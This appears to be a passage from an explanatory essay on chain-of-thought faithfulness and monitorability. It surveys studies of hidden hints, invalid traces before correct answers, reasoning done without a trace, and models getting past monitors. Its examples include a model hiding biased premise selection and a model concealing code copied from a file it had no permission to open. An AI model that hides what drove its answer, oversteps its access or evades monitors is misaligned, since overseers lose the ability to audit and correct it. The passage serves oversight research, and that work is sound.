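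In that case the model would have no valid argument, and a sound checker would reject whatever it wrote. A checker gives less protection when the model has to make a choice. If a model is comparing two job applicants, Ana may have more experience and Ben a better test score. A model that favours Ben because of his age can cite the test and leave out Ana's experience, and every line of its argument will be correct. The bias is in the selection of premises, which checking each step doesn't cover.

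Methods can stay hidden in the same way. A model may correctly explain why its code works even though it copied the code from a file it had no permission to open.

### Faithfulness, validity and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what determined the answer. No trace is completely faithful, because no readable text could report all the arithmetic inside a network. Researchers therefore test one factor at a time. If changing the factor changes the answer, a faithful trace should include it. Such a test can show that a trace is unfaithful, but a trace that passes may still omit other factors.

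Validity depends only on the text, while faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the model. The table gives four possible traces for the question about g, assuming the user's remark decided the answer.

| Trace | Contains a valid argument? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "c is given, and c implies g, so g." | Yes | No |
| "The user is fairly sure, so g." | No | Yes |
| "The user is fairly sure, so I'll agree. It also follows from c and 'c implies g'." | Yes | Yes |
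| "d is given, so g." | No | No |

Monitorability is a third property. OpenAI's researchers use a definition from earlier work, "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions", such as whether it will cause harm. A trace is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict the behaviour they are watching for. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines the term more broadly and also counts actions, outputs and other evidence.

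*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that a monitor doesn't need a completely faithful trace. Hidden reasoning about harmless tasks is acceptable if the trace shows the reasoning behind dangerous ones. For example, a model might misdescribe how it multiplied two numbers and still write out a plan to tamper with tests.

A faithful trace is useless to a monitor who can't follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility and coverage, which Anwar and colleagues also scored, and keeps both separate from faithfulness. A trace can set out every step an answer needs in plain words even if the model used different reasoning to reach that answer.

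Monitoring can also fail because the monitor is weak, even when the trace fully discloses the model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. If several conditions fail, the earliest one shows where monitoring first failed.

### Hints that change the answer

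Researchers commonly test a trace's faithfulness by asking the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert chose B. If the model switches to B with the hint, a faithful trace should mention the hint. Macar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 as evidence that traces can omit this kind of causally relevant information.

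*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies the test to twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights and looks separately at the trace and the answer a user would see. Hints influenced 10,506 answers, which divide as follows.

| | Answer acknowledges the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Trace acknowledges the hint | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read the traces would have found the hint in about 88% of these cases, compared with about a third for someone who read only the answers. The visible answer is a kind of shortened trace that the model itself writes, and in more than half the cases it left out the evidence.

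The gap was wider for some models in *Lie to Me* (2026). GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of its traces and 5.3% of its answers. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. The study also found that models were less faithful about hints that apply social pressure than about hints that involve breaking rules.

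A model can acknowledge a hint without giving it as the reason for its answer. It can write "the user suggests B, but I'll work it out myself" and still choose B because of the suggestion, so the figure of 88% may overstate how faithful the traces were. But a model's answers also vary from run to run. If some answers changed by chance, the hint had no influence for the traces to record in those cases, and counting them understates how faithful the traces were.

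Macar and colleagues describe several ways an unmentioned hint could work. It might cause a highly illogical step, or it might add a slight bias that builds up over the whole trace. Checking each step against its premises could catch the illogical step but would probably miss the slight bias, because each step might be reasonable even if the choice of steps is skewed.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a passage into the trace itself, telling the model to leave out something its answer would normally include, such as Einstein. The passage gives either a mild reason (fringe groups have adopted his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). As the title indicates, the planted reasoning affects the answers, but the models don't disclose it. A trace can therefore determine an answer even when the model's account of that answer is misleading.

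### Right answers after invalid traces

A trace can also contain steps that are simply wrong and still precede a right answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers need traces that a program can check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had half a billion parameters and learned from A*, the search algorithm described in the section on relevance. As A* ran, it printed a line each time it added a cell to its list of places to explore and each time it finished with one. The line

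create 3 4 c5 c9

means that the cell in column 3, row 4 is 5 steps from the start and an estimated 9 from the goal. The estimate is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls, so the goal might be in column 10, row 6.

These lines are a log, and the path that A* returns is extracted from it, much as a prover extracts a proof. When A* prints the lines, they record operations it has carried out, but a trained model can write the same lines without carrying out those operations. Software can check whether the lines follow the algorithm's rules.

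Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid trace before a correct path. Such a trace can't be an accurate log of an A* search, so the model must have found the path at least partly by other means. Reinforcement learning increased the number of correct paths but didn't consistently make the traces more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. The length of a trace was largely unrelated to how much computation the maze required.

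Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze in the training data with the trace from a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The mismatched traces may have helped partly because they still had the right format, or because writing them gave the model more computation before it produced a path.

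This is strong evidence that a right answer doesn't show that the trace before it is sound. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary traces affect answers, because these small models were trained only on mazes. A language model has learned from large amounts of text how English statements relate to one another, and experiments that replace individual sentences in its trace show that their content can change its answer.

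### How much models can work out without writing

When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the model's trace has to contain some of the work, but on easier tasks the reasoning that decides the answer may never appear. The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down therefore limits what anyone can learn from its traces, and that amount has grown quickly.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) examines two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how well it can shape its trace when instructed, called controllability. Models that predict text better before fine-tuning (lower perplexity) also reason better without a trace, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.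 Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and reasoning without a trace.

The finding about reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with one from March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on problems with an added instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters. Each model followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of its traces. One small model's compliance rate fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the kind of training, and the low compliance rates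 from March are no longer a safe guide.

AISI's findings are consistent with Wang and colleagues'. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In simulated tests, recent models also got past monitors more often than earlier ones.

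Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates the limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI's model card for Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

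OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the most recent broad comparison, from December 2025, found that in almost every setting, monitors that read traces did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

Trace length alone is a poor guide to monitorability, though. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times for each token they write. When the number of passes rose from four to eight, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in trace length. Extra passes add computation that never appears as text, so a trace can stay the same length while recording a smaller share of the computation.

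### What minimizing a trace removes

Consider a model that has to recommend one of two suppliers:

1. A charges 4,000 euros and B charges 4,600.
2. The user's brother-in-law runs B, so the user would probably like me to pick B.
3. The goods have to arrive within ten days.
4. A takes three weeks to deliver and B takes one.
5. So the user should choose B.

The minimal argument is lines 3 to 5. It omits line 2 because the conclusion follows without it and no later line relies on it. A causal test would probably discard line 2 too, because the deadline rules out A and the model would choose B anyway. Yet an auditor would want to see line 2, because on an order with no deadline the same tendency could cost the user 600 euros.

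The objection to minimizing a trace before anyone reviews it is that minimization removes what the conclusion doesn't need, which usually includes signs of a bad motive or a forbidden method. A better minimizer removes these signs more thoroughly.

Short arguments are easier to check than long traces, which take time to read and make mistakes easy to miss among irrelevant lines. Models have trouble with irrelevant material too, as o4-mini did when it had to write proofs from lists full of irrelevant axioms. A complete, valid argument from true premises also supports its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion for another reason. Reading the full trace gives no such assurance, because a monitor who finds nothing suspicious may be reading one of the traces that leave out the hint.

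The reduced argument suits a reader who wants to know whether the conclusion is true, provided it states every premise, including those the trace left unstated. The full trace suits someone investigating the model's conduct or looking for the source of a mistake, which may be in a line of reasoning the model later abandoned.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigations are the strongest reason to keep the whole trace, because nobody can know in advance which line an investigator will need.

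### Keeping the full trace and the reduced argument

These uses conflict only if the shortened argument replaces the full trace. A developer can keep both and link each line of the shortened argument to its place in the trace. A reader can then check the shortened argument and return to the trace when a line looks doubtful, while a monitor searches the full trace for signs of misconduct.

The full trace also allows other reductions later. Researchers can extract several unsatisfiable cores from one SAT solver log. Similarly, if someone reduced a trace to its argument about delivery times, an auditor could still extract every line about the user's wishes, provided the full trace was kept.

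Shortening a saved copy of a trace doesn't affect the model, but training on shortened traces changes what the model writes next, so there may be no fuller version to save. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for the content of its trace could make the trace less faithful, and that rewarding only good-looking final answers could do the same, because the same parts of the network often produce both the trace and the answer. The damage may be partly reversible. Anwar and colleagues used further training to undo some of the effects of compression, and this training also improved monitorability in a model trained against a monitor and in one fine-tuned on synthetic documents.

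Anything the model never wrote is missing from both copies. In the study of twelve models, the hint appeared nowhere in 11.8% of cases. The researchers knew about those hints because they had added them and compared the answers with and without them. To run such a comparison after the fact, an investigator also needs the exact question, the version of the model and its settings. In the supplier example, the investigator could remove the deadline from the question and sample the model's recommendation many times, first with the brother-in-law running B and then with a stranger running it. If the model recommends B much more often in the first case, the family connection influences its choice, even if no trace mentions it.
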